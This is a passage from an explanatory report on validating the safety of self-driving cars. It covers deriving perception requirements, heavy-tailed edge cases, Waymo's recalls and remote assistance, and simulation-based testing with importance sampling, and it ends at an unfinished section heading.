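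Abrecht and colleagues add that an ODD can list types of road and weather but not every texture, colour and pattern of light. They recommend using the ODD to decide where to collect data, then recording real driving there to capture details that nobody planned for.

A restricted ODD also creates a new perception task, because the car has to recognise when it has left the ODD. For example, a rule against driving in thick fog offers no protection if the car's sensors fail to detect the fog.

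### Working down from the vehicle to the detector

To set the required accuracy, engineers can start with the harm they want to prevent. Salay and colleagues' analysis of a car approaching a stopped vehicle is an application of their method, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception). ISCaP is a template for one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It turns the sum of harm over situations into a budget, by setting a limit γ on crashes caused by perception errors and dividing it among the hazardous situations:

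γ ≥ r + Σ Eₛ × Mₛ × Hₛ

The new term, r, covers every situation the engineers left out. They then split Mₛ, the probability that perception fails in a situation, by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and convert it into a per-frame error rate.

In the stopped-car example, we can work backwards from an acceptable crash rate to a requirement for the detector. Suppose a company will accept one such crash in 20 million miles. Under the assumptions of the original calculation, the detector can miss the car ahead in at most about 3.8% of frames, compared with the 5.2% measured in ordinary scenes. Lowering the miss rate by less than one and a half percentage points would reduce the estimated risk about fortyfold, because a crash requires so many misses.

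Engineers can check a requirement like this without driving enormous distances. If an improved detector truly missed 3% of ordinary frames, about 3,000 representative frames would be enough to show with 99% confidence that it was within the limit. By the rule of three, showing the same thing on the road with 95% confidence would take 60 million miles without such a crash. When engineers retrain the detector, they need to repeat only the frame tests, since most of the argument doesn't depend on which detector the car uses.

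The saving still depends on misses being independent and on r, for which the case study gives no value. The study covers one hazard, using data recorded in and around a small German city in daylight and clear summer weather.

Salay and colleagues suggest estimating r from a US government list of the situations that lead to crashes. The list covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, leaving 0.6% for everything else. As they acknowledge, this assumes that crashes caused by human drivers are a good guide to crashes caused by automated ones. But a network may fail in situations so easy for people that they almost never appear in human crash records.

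Requirements also become harder to derive at the lower levels. One practitioner interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues could estimate from what the car had to do how accurate a system needed to be, but could not work out how precise the annotations had to be.

### Using human sight as the standard

Engineers can avoid defining a category by using people's judgements as the reference. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image shouldn't affect the network's answer if it doesn't affect what people see.

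Hu and colleagues measured each change to an image on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. They then altered photographs with and without cars from ImageNet, a large research collection, using eight effects, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. About 2,000 people took part. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants chose "car" or "not car". For each effect, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. They then found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly.

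For frost, that point was 0.84, so a network's accuracy must not fall when frost changes an image by up to that amount. Hu and colleagues also require consistency, meaning that a network should keep giving the same answer for changes of up to 0.91. Engineers can check consistency on unlabelled images.

None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The size of the shortfall varied widely:

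- ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.6% accuracy to 99.1% with frost.
- A network tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% with altered contrast.

The test was very hard to pass, so the overall result is less damning than it sounds. With random noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61 points. Given that much sampling error, the model could have passed only by being about 1 point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals, which would put its accuracy above 100%. The size of each drop is therefore more informative than the number of failures.

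This method gives engineers a measurable limit without requiring them to define a car. But the limit is relative to the network's own performance on clear images. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network meets the accuracy requirement even though it recognises only a third of the images both before and after the change. Engineers would need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear images.

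The limits also don't transfer from one kind of image to another. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a new camera might require a new experiment. The study covered still images of cars, and pedestrians in moving traffic may be harder. Where people see badly, such as on a dark road, the network only has to meet a low standard under this method, even though lidar could do much better.

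### Checking the properties that can be stated

Some properties of perception are easy to write down even though the whole task isn't. One type is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output as it was:

F(g(x)) = F(x)

Here F is the network, x is an image and g is the change, such as adding snow or moving a pedestrian slightly to one side. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using such properties to choose the type of network, generate training examples and test the result. An invariant applies to every image, labelled or not, so it covers far more than the training set. But a network that never recognises the person in the dinosaur costume, with or without snow, still satisfies the snow invariant.

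A more ambitious approach is to prove that the car stays safe despite perception errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which give a set of outputs for each true state of the vehicle that must include everything the perception system could report, at least in some part of the environment. Engineers can then try to prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever of those outputs it receives. For example, if a camera never misjudges the car's position in its lane by more than 20 cm, the proof only has to cover errors up to that size.

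Researchers have used data to build such contracts for lane keeping and automatic aircraft landing, where a few numbers describe most of what matters. A city street contains an unknown number of people and vehicles, which makes a useful contract much harder to write. The proof also holds only while perception meets the contract, so if low sun causes a single error of 40 cm, a proof that assumes errors of at most 20 cm no longer applies.

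Engineers can also check the outputs while the car is driving. At ten frames a second, a person running at 5 metres per second moves half a metre between frames. If a pedestrian appears to jump 10 metres from one frame to the next, or vanishes from an open road, perception has made a mistake, and the car can slow down. These checks catch unstable detections, but not a person who never appeared in the output.

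A second sensor may detect that person, but *Connected Dependability Cage* notes that redundancy alone doesn't show which sensor is right.

### Requirements that fall behind the software

Even the requirements that engineers can specify may become outdated. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists, mostly from companies, between March and June 2025. They found that written requirements fall behind the system when developers retrain networks, change sensors or add functions. For example, if a system that used to detect objects starts to predict their movement as well, its requirements may not state how accurate or fast the predictions must be, which leaves testers with no threshold to apply.

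The interviews show how this can happen, but not how often it does or whether it has caused crashes. The study focused on the Swedish car industry, and robotaxi companies may work differently. Still, a requirement supports a claim about the current software only if someone has kept the requirement up to date and tested that software against it.

### Human drivers have no specification either

Nobody has specified human perception, yet governments license people to drive after a road test of an hour or so. By that standard, hundreds of millions of miles of driving might seem more than enough to license a self-driving car.

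The argument does show that a complete specification should not be required before a car is allowed on the road. No human driver could meet that requirement, and imposing it could keep cars that would save lives off the road. But a driving test can be short only because examiners already know a great deal about people.

Driving examiners know that learners share their categories, such as "pedestrian". A learner who recognises pedestrians during the test has spent a lifetime seeing people in all sorts of clothes, and will almost certainly recognise one in a dinosaur costume later. Salay and Czarnecki describe all humans as experts at recognising pedestrians. If a neural network passed the same test, we would have much less assurance that it would recognise a pedestrian in the costume.

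The size of the difference is uncertain. ResNet50's small losses on altered photographs suggest that networks can come close to people on ordinary images, so this reply depends mainly on unusual ones. A practitioner told Habibullah and colleagues that human drivers are very good at edge cases and that neural networks will not be. This was one person's opinion in 2021 or 2022, and developers have since added models intended to interpret rare scenes.

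People also know how human drivers tend to fail. They drink, get tired, look at their phones and see poorly in the dark, and societies respond with alcohol limits, eyesight tests and street lighting. A network's weaknesses may be much harder to predict. This advantage of human drivers should shrink as companies learn from their fleets how networks fail, and people still die from human failings that are well known.

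A further difference is that human drivers don't all make the same mistake, whereas every car in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose drivers meet an unusual kind of road user 1,000 times a year:

| | Chance | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, 1 in 100 of whom fails | certain | about 10 |
| Fleet whose software handles the case | 99% | 0 |
| Fleet whose software has the flaw | 1% | 1,000 |

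On average, the fleet also has 10 failures a year, but its worst outcome is a hundred times as bad. However, a company that finds the flaw can correct every car with one update, while teaching one person to recognise the road user doesn't help other drivers. Shared software is therefore most dangerous when a flaw does a lot of harm before anyone notices it, for example when a new kind of vehicle becomes popular in many cities at once.

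## Edge cases and situations nobody listed

People use "edge case" for both a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a stopped school bus, but a large robotaxi fleet encounters thousands of school buses a week and may never encounter the costume. This difference matters for premise 4, that a good record will hold in situations the record doesn't include. The term covers at least four kinds of problem, and more driving helps with some much more than others.

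| Kind | Example | What more driving does |
|---|---|---|
| Rare event | A flooded road | Adds examples, but slowly |
| Event new to the system | Snow, for a fleet trained in the desert | Adds examples quickly once the company drives in the right place |
| Common event handled badly | A stopped school bus | Exposes the fault but doesn't correct it |
| Unusual combination of ordinary things | A stop sign on a pole that a construction worker is holding | Covers only a tiny share of the combinations |

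In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman counts anything missing or under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. Winter coats qualify if a company collected its data in summer. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

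This definition sensibly does not depend on whether people find a situation odd. But Koopman also says that any mistake the car makes means it has met an edge case, unless equipment is defective. That makes the term too broad to explain anything. A car may have seen plenty of examples and still fail because two of its features conflict, and collecting more data could then be the wrong remedy.

Koopman's stop-sign example shows why combinations of ordinary elements are hard. If someone is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car could do the wrong thing even if its detector labelled the person, pole and sign correctly in both scenes. With 1,000 elements, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million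 groups of three. Most need no special treatment, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

### The ISO 21448 grid

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | Low sun that blinds the cameras, until engineers deal with it |
| Unknown | A dinosaur costume that the network happens to recognise | A new kind of vehicle whose path the software predicts wrongly |

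Engineers discover unknown situations through testing and driving. If a situation is unsafe, they can correct the software to make it safe or exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD). They can't list the unsafe situations that are still unknown, so they have to argue that the risk from those is acceptably low.

The grid describes one version of the software, so an update can move a situation from safe to unsafe.

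### Why a billion miles may not be enough

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines testing a vehicle for a billion miles, with an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. The value of the test depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
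| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average appearances of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | very long, as hardly any remain | 1.01 million miles |

A distribution like the one in the right-hand column has a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of surprise is extremely rare but together they account for all the surprises. To halve the rate of surprises, that fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles and fix every one it met, which would take almost 350 years at Waymo's early-2026 pace. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

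A fleet that can't improve may still be safer than human drivers. If it met one surprise per million miles and every surprise injured someone, that would still be well below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. But the US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would be worse than human drivers if more than about one surprise in 90 killed someone, and fixing the kinds of surprise it had already seen would barely help.

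The example also assumes that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that fixing one member fixes the whole family. The same billion miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles.

How well learned software generalises is therefore a central question. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case doesn't work, because new ones keep appearing. A 16-year-old with little experience can reason through an unfamiliar scene, and Olson thinks software that reasons about how people behave would need much less data. Koopman, however, thinks machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly, and he doesn't expect the industry to solve the heavy-tail training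 problem in the foreseeable future. Engineers can test for generalisation by leaving a whole family of situations out of the training data and checking whether the car handles it.

### Estimating the risk from kinds nobody has seen

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, and nobody yet knows how many kinds of surprise a self-driving fleet could meet. Engineers can still estimate the risk from unseen kinds with the Good-Turing method. They sort the fleet's surprises into kinds and count how many kinds have appeared exactly once.

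If N₁ kinds have appeared once in n miles, the estimated rate of surprises from kinds not yet seen is

N₁ / n

To see why, suppose kind i occurs λᵢ times per mile on average. Under the Poisson model, the chance of not seeing it in n miles is e^(−λᵢn), so unseen kinds contribute an average of Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢn) surprises per mile. The chance of seeing kind i exactly once is λᵢn × e^(−λᵢn), so the expected number of kinds seen once is n times this sum. Dividing that expected number by n gives the average rate of surprises from unseen kinds.

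In Koopman's heavy-tailed case, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind. The estimated rate of surprises from unseen kinds is then 0.99 per million miles, or 99% of the total. If there were only 100 kinds, almost every kind would have appeared several times, and the estimate would be close to zero. The two cases have the same surprise rate over the same distance, but they can be distinguished by the number of kinds seen only once.

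A real log would probably fall in between. Suppose a fleet records 400 surprises in 50 million miles, including 60 kinds that appeared only once. Kinds not yet in the log would then account for about 60/400, or 15%, of the fleet's future surprises. If engineers fixed every kind in the log perfectly, the rate of surprises would fall from 8 per million miles to about 1.2. Chance alone could make the estimate of 1.2 wrong by a quarter or more.

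The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Future driving must resemble past driving. A new city, season or software version can introduce kinds of surprise that the old log says nothing about.
- The surprises must be independent. If seven cars enter the same closed lane on one night, a kind that has really appeared once looks like one that has appeared seven times.
- People must sort the surprises sensibly. Splitting "flooded road" by depth, lighting and road type creates more one-off kinds. A reasonable rule is to put two events together if the same fix would cover both.
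- The company must notice the surprises. If perception misses a pedestrian who then steps back, the log may contain nothing.

The method also estimates frequency, not harm, so the unseen 15% could cause much more than 15% of the deaths. Outsiders can't apply it using crash reports alone, because many dangerous surprises don't end in a crash.

### Why learning slows in the tail

A network may learn slowly even from rare situations the fleet has encountered. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) derive this for a simple network in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They write for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they end by directing readers to the company's own workaround.

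In their model, 90% of the training examples are of one common type that has two equally good answers, just as a driver can sometimes pass an obstacle safely on either side. Each of these examples records one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remaining 10% are spread over many rare types, each with one right answer. Training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network after every example.

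A rare type that makes up a share p of the data appears about pT times in T examples. Each appearance pushes the relevant number in the right direction, so the useful signal grows in proportion to pT. The common examples push the same number up or down at random. These pushes mostly cancel out, but the remaining noise grows in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The network can learn the rare type reliably only when the signal is at least comparable to the noise, which requires roughly

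T ≥ 1/(d × p²)

A type that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data. If d is 1,000, a one-in-a-million type needs about a billion examples, including 1,000 of that type. A one-in-ten-million type needs about 100 billion, including 10,000 of that type.

The total amount of data needed depends on how heavy the tail of rare situations is. Suppose the frequency of the r-th most common rare type is proportional to r^(−β), so that a smaller β means a heavier tail, and let ε be the share of situations the network hasn't learned. The number of examples needed to reach a given ε is then proportional to 1/ε^(2β/(β−1)). Halving ε takes 16 times as much data when β is 2, and 1,024 times as much when β is 1.25.

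Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suspect that large modern networks do even worse, but they prove the result only for a network with one hidden layer. Engineers can also train on rare cases more often than they occur on the road. In this model, making a type of case 100 times as common in the training data reduces the data needed to learn it by a factor of 10,000. Engineers first have to find these cases or create them in simulation. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew.

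The result applies more directly to networks that imitate human driving than to pedestrian detectors, because the noise comes from common situations with several right answers, and the question of whether an object is a pedestrian usually has only one. It is therefore a stronger argument against relying on more data to train a single network for the whole driving task, as some of Mobileye's competitors do, than against learned perception in general.

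### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 show how much these problems can vary. NHTSA publishes the recall reports, but they contain Waymo's own account of what went wrong.

#### Stopped school buses

School buses are common. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with them every week (Education Week, 2026). The correct behaviour was also clear, because Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a bus displays its stop signals.

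NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus could drive on because the software classified it as blocking the bus. By this account, the system had recognised the bus, and the failure was in prediction and decision-making. Engineers had specified that the car should stop for school buses and that it should not block them, but had not ensured that stopping took priority.

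Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. If its cars met even 2,000 school buses a week during those seven weeks, they received fewer than one citation per thousand encounters. But citations miss some violations, and many of the buses would not have been stopped. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district documented.

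The crash rate could stay low because passing a bus illegally causes a crash only if someone is in the way and the car fails to avoid them. Waymo says its system for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout. But the safety margin may sometimes have been small. The Straits Times reports that in one of the Austin incidents, the car drove on while a student was crossing.

Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a query into whether the update worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency will also look for the causes of the incidents since the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

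Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is hard to train out of software that learns the whole driving task at once. He cites a Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. His explanation is speculative, and the incidents after that attempt may have several causes, since at least one involved a mistake by a remote assistant.

#### Flooded roads

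Flooded roads are rare in most places, though heavy rain gives some warning of them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo's engineers had clearly anticipated floods, because the software could detect and respond to them. Its response was inadequate on faster roads, which suggests a failure in decision-making. Perception may also have contributed if the car could detect the water but not estimate its depth, though the recall report doesn't establish whether this happened.

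That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating where and when faster roads were at high risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD while engineers worked on a permanent fix. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first restrictions apparently didn't cover every dangerous flood.

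A few flooded roads barely change a crash rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles. A car can also enter deep water without hitting anything and still risk losing control and endangering a passenger.

#### Freeway construction zones

Construction zones are common on American freeways, but Waymo only began driverless freeway service in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo cars drove into construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Because all 13 events happened on three days, they are weaker evidence than 13 independent events would be.

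The rule against entering a closed lane was easy to state because signs and cones have standard meanings, but listing every arrangement of cones, signs, vehicles and workers is much harder. The Phoenix events were at least partly perception failures, because the cars didn't recognise the signs. For the Bay Area events, the report lists the cause as failing to recognise the zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so perception, decision-making or both may have failed.

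Waymo updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on the 25th. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The company then suspended freeway service in other states.

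The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports both the ban and the newspaper's finding that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The ban is compatible with a falling crash rate. Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so even a serious collision there would not have changed its main result.

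On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, along with one for intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. In the collision behind the intersection recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. An officer directing traffic and a blocked view are both ordinary, but their combination made the situation difficult.

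### Recognising the unfamiliar

Since developers can't prepare a car for every situation, Koopman argues that it also needs to detect when it faces one it wasn't prepared for. Researchers call this novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. One approach measures how far a new input is from the training data in the network's internal representation of scenes. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Engineers can also use the network's own confidence, but this is often misleading.

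A standard classifier turns a score zₖ for each category into a probability:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across the categories its engineers chose. Suppose a network was trained without any images of electric scooters, and it gives a scooter rider scores of 5 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle. The softmax formula converts these scores into a 97.6% probability for "pedestrian". It only compares the known categories with one another, so one of them can get a high probability even if none fits.

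Measuring how far an input is from the training data works best for obvious outliers. In Koopman's example, a system has learned from dry roads and wet roads. A frozen road is far from both, but a damp road lies between them, and the system may treat it as one or the other. The method can also miss unusual combinations of objects, because each object looks familiar.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's early-2026 pace, and encounters 200 dangerous surprises. An alarm that catches 90% of them but goes off wrongly once every 1,000 miles would produce 180 useful warnings a year and 200,000 false ones, or about 550 false ones a day. With a false alarm every 10 miles, there would be about 55,000 a day. People who review so many harmless scenes may start to dismiss the real warnings.

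#### Slowing and stopping

A car can reduce the danger of a strange scene without fully understanding it, by slowing down, leaving more space or stopping. Waymo's June 2026 construction-zone update, for example, makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone.

Stopping has its own risks. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. CBS News also mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. A sensible precaution for one car can cause widespread disruption when many cars take it at once.

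#### Asking a person

The car can also request help from a remote assistant. Koopman thinks general robotaxi service isn't currently viable without remote assistance, except within very tight operating limits. For remote assistance to work safely, the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene and have enough time and control to help. The company also has to limit the assistants' mistakes, because the car may be unable to correct them.

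In January 2026, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that it wasn't facing a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and that four others passed the bus before the agent, who was in Michigan, answered. The Waymo then drove past the bus, and another car followed it.

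The car had stopped and requested help at the right time, so the human's wrong answer was the immediate cause of the violation. But the system also let that one answer override the reason the car had stopped. Waiting a little longer for a bus usually does far less harm than passing a child who is about to cross. A safer design could require stronger evidence to drive on than to stay put, such as agreement from a second agent or a fresh check of the bus's lights.

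A remote assistant has less time to help when the car is moving faster. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 580 metres in 20 seconds, so it must slow down or stop without waiting for help. Remote assistance can therefore resolve a standoff with a bus, but it can't protect a pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

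Staffing is harder when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. Twenty-five agents can handle that comfortably. If a power cut makes every car ask at the same time, the last one waits about 40 minutes. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those caused by earthquakes and hurricanes.

Koopman considers remote assistants part of the safety system, and says company executives play down that role by comparing them to a friend who offers optional advice over the phone. The comparison is partly fair, because the car still steers and brakes and can still avoid a pedestrian. But in Austin the car acted on wrong advice from an assistant. Waymo also made more remote assistance part of its remedy for freeway construction zones, which supports Koopman's view.

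## Testing by scenario and simulation

Most miles of driving include no officer directing traffic and no child running out between parked cars, so engineers learn little from them about how a car would handle either. In scenario testing, engineers deliberately create such situations in a simulator or on a test track and repeat them with variations. This can replace an enormous number of uneventful miles. But engineers can't turn the results into a crash rate unless they know which situations occur on the road and how often. Many simulators also don't test perception, because they give the driving software the true position of every object.

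### From a situation to a crash rate

Engineers usually start with a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead". They then choose the quantities that can vary and give each a range, which produces a logical scenario. Choosing one value from each range produces a concrete scenario, which is a single test.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the cut-in, in which another car moves into the tested car's lane. The other car keeps a constant speed, so two numbers define each test: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. If the tested car is closing at v = 10 m/s when the gap is d = 20 m, it must brake at v²/2d = 2.5 m/s² to avoid contact. With a gap of 10 m, it must brake at 5 m/s².

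Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to find out which combinations occur. They graded each combination by comparing the braking it required with how hard human drivers braked in such situations. They left out the trivial cases and those in which a crash was unavoidable, and tested 36 of the rest.

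The overall crash rate then comes from the same kind of sum over situations as the rate of harm from perception errors. Suppose a company tests three types:

| Situation | Occurrences per million miles | Chance of a crash each time | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Officer directing traffic | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

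The estimated total is 0.3 crashes per million miles. If officers direct traffic ten times as often as the company thinks, the true rate is 1.2, four times the estimate. If the company leaves officers off its list of situations, the estimate falls to 0.2, and no number of extra cut-in tests would expose the omission. An accurate estimate therefore requires a complete list of situations and their true frequencies, and a heavy tail makes the list very hard to complete.

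Crash records help identify only some of the scenarios to test. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills to match types of crash that made up 63.3% of those reported in one Michigan county in 2021. Those crashes mostly involved human drivers, and software may crash in ways that people don't. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the methods ISO 21448 recommends for evaluating unknown hazardous situations include exploring real roads and long-term fleet testing.

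### Importance sampling

Simulating traffic exactly as it occurs would waste nearly all the computing time on safe driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for the exaggeration. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x on the road, q(x) its probability in the simulator, and C(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash probability p is

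p = Σ P(x) C(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × C(x)

p ≈ (1/n) × (the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in a crash)

where n is the number of simulated runs. The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles and the car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins, or once in 10 million miles. Measuring this crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, or 960 million miles of ordinary driving. If the simulator puts a dangerous cut-in into every second mile, about 19,000 simulated miles are enough. Each simulated crash then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, to correct for the extra cut-ins.

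An error in the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins causes a proportional error in the estimated crash rate. If the assumed frequency is one in 100,000 miles but the true frequency is one in 20,000, every weight is five times too small, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more simulations would only narrow the error bars around the wrong figure. Measuring the frequency to within 20% takes about 96 real cut-ins, or 9.6 million miles of recorded traffic. Engineers can use recordings from human-driven cars, and reuse them for later software versions, as long as other drivers don't cut in on robotaxis more often than they do on people.

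The method also reduces the miles needed only for dangers that the simulator makes more common. Suppose the car has a second fault, which causes one crash per million miles of driving without a cut-in. The 19,000 simulated miles include about 9,500 such miles, so the chance of seeing one of these crashes is less than 1%. The test would almost always give a rate of about one crash in 10 million miles, when the true rate was 11 crashes in 10 million miles.

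### Letting software search for danger

Engineers can have software search for dangerous situations instead of choosing them by hand. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of California freeway. One was the car being tested, and the other five were driven by models trained on recorded traffic. The software ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, and shifted the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards the ones in that group. After many rounds, the surrounding cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

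The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation, a useful but modest gain. At one danger threshold, however, its probability estimate was 19% below the figure from 1.3 million random runs, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. O'Kelly and colleagues tested several thresholds, so this gap may be due to chance. But estimates also tend to be too low when the search rarely samples one kind of danger.

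In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger savings by using reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, to decide when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost every moment of driving was safe and contained no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the safe moments, 99.3% of all time steps in one experiment, from the training data.

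On a simulated two-lane highway, the method raised the tested car's crash rate from one in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic to about one in 310. After weighting, 91,000 runs gave the same precision as 190 million runs without the method. This reduction of about 2,100-fold was much smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in the crash rate, because crashes with very unequal weights give a less precise estimate than the same number with equal weights.

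Feng and colleagues also found that when they trained the network on data from its own changing behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They could detect this error because they had also run 234 million simulations of ordinary traffic for comparison, a check that engineers don't have if they use the method to avoid those runs.

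#### Results from 2026

In Part II of their study, Liu and colleagues apply this approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated version of the University of Michigan's test track. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million. Autoware is a research platform, so the result is not evidence about commercial robotaxis.

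The realism of the simulated traffic is harder to judge. In Liu and colleagues' method, each simulated human driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crash types resembled local crash records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's data. This agreement would be stronger evidence of realism without the tuning. It also doesn't show whether the simulated drivers would respond to an unusual robotaxi as people do.

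The tests were more clearly useful for finding faults, which doesn't depend on the weights. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another run, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

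In a separate test of the 14 driving skills, Autoware passed six. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk, but collided in 79% of the cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. Poor perception can't explain those collisions, because the software received the pedestrian's true position throughout.

### Replaying real crashes

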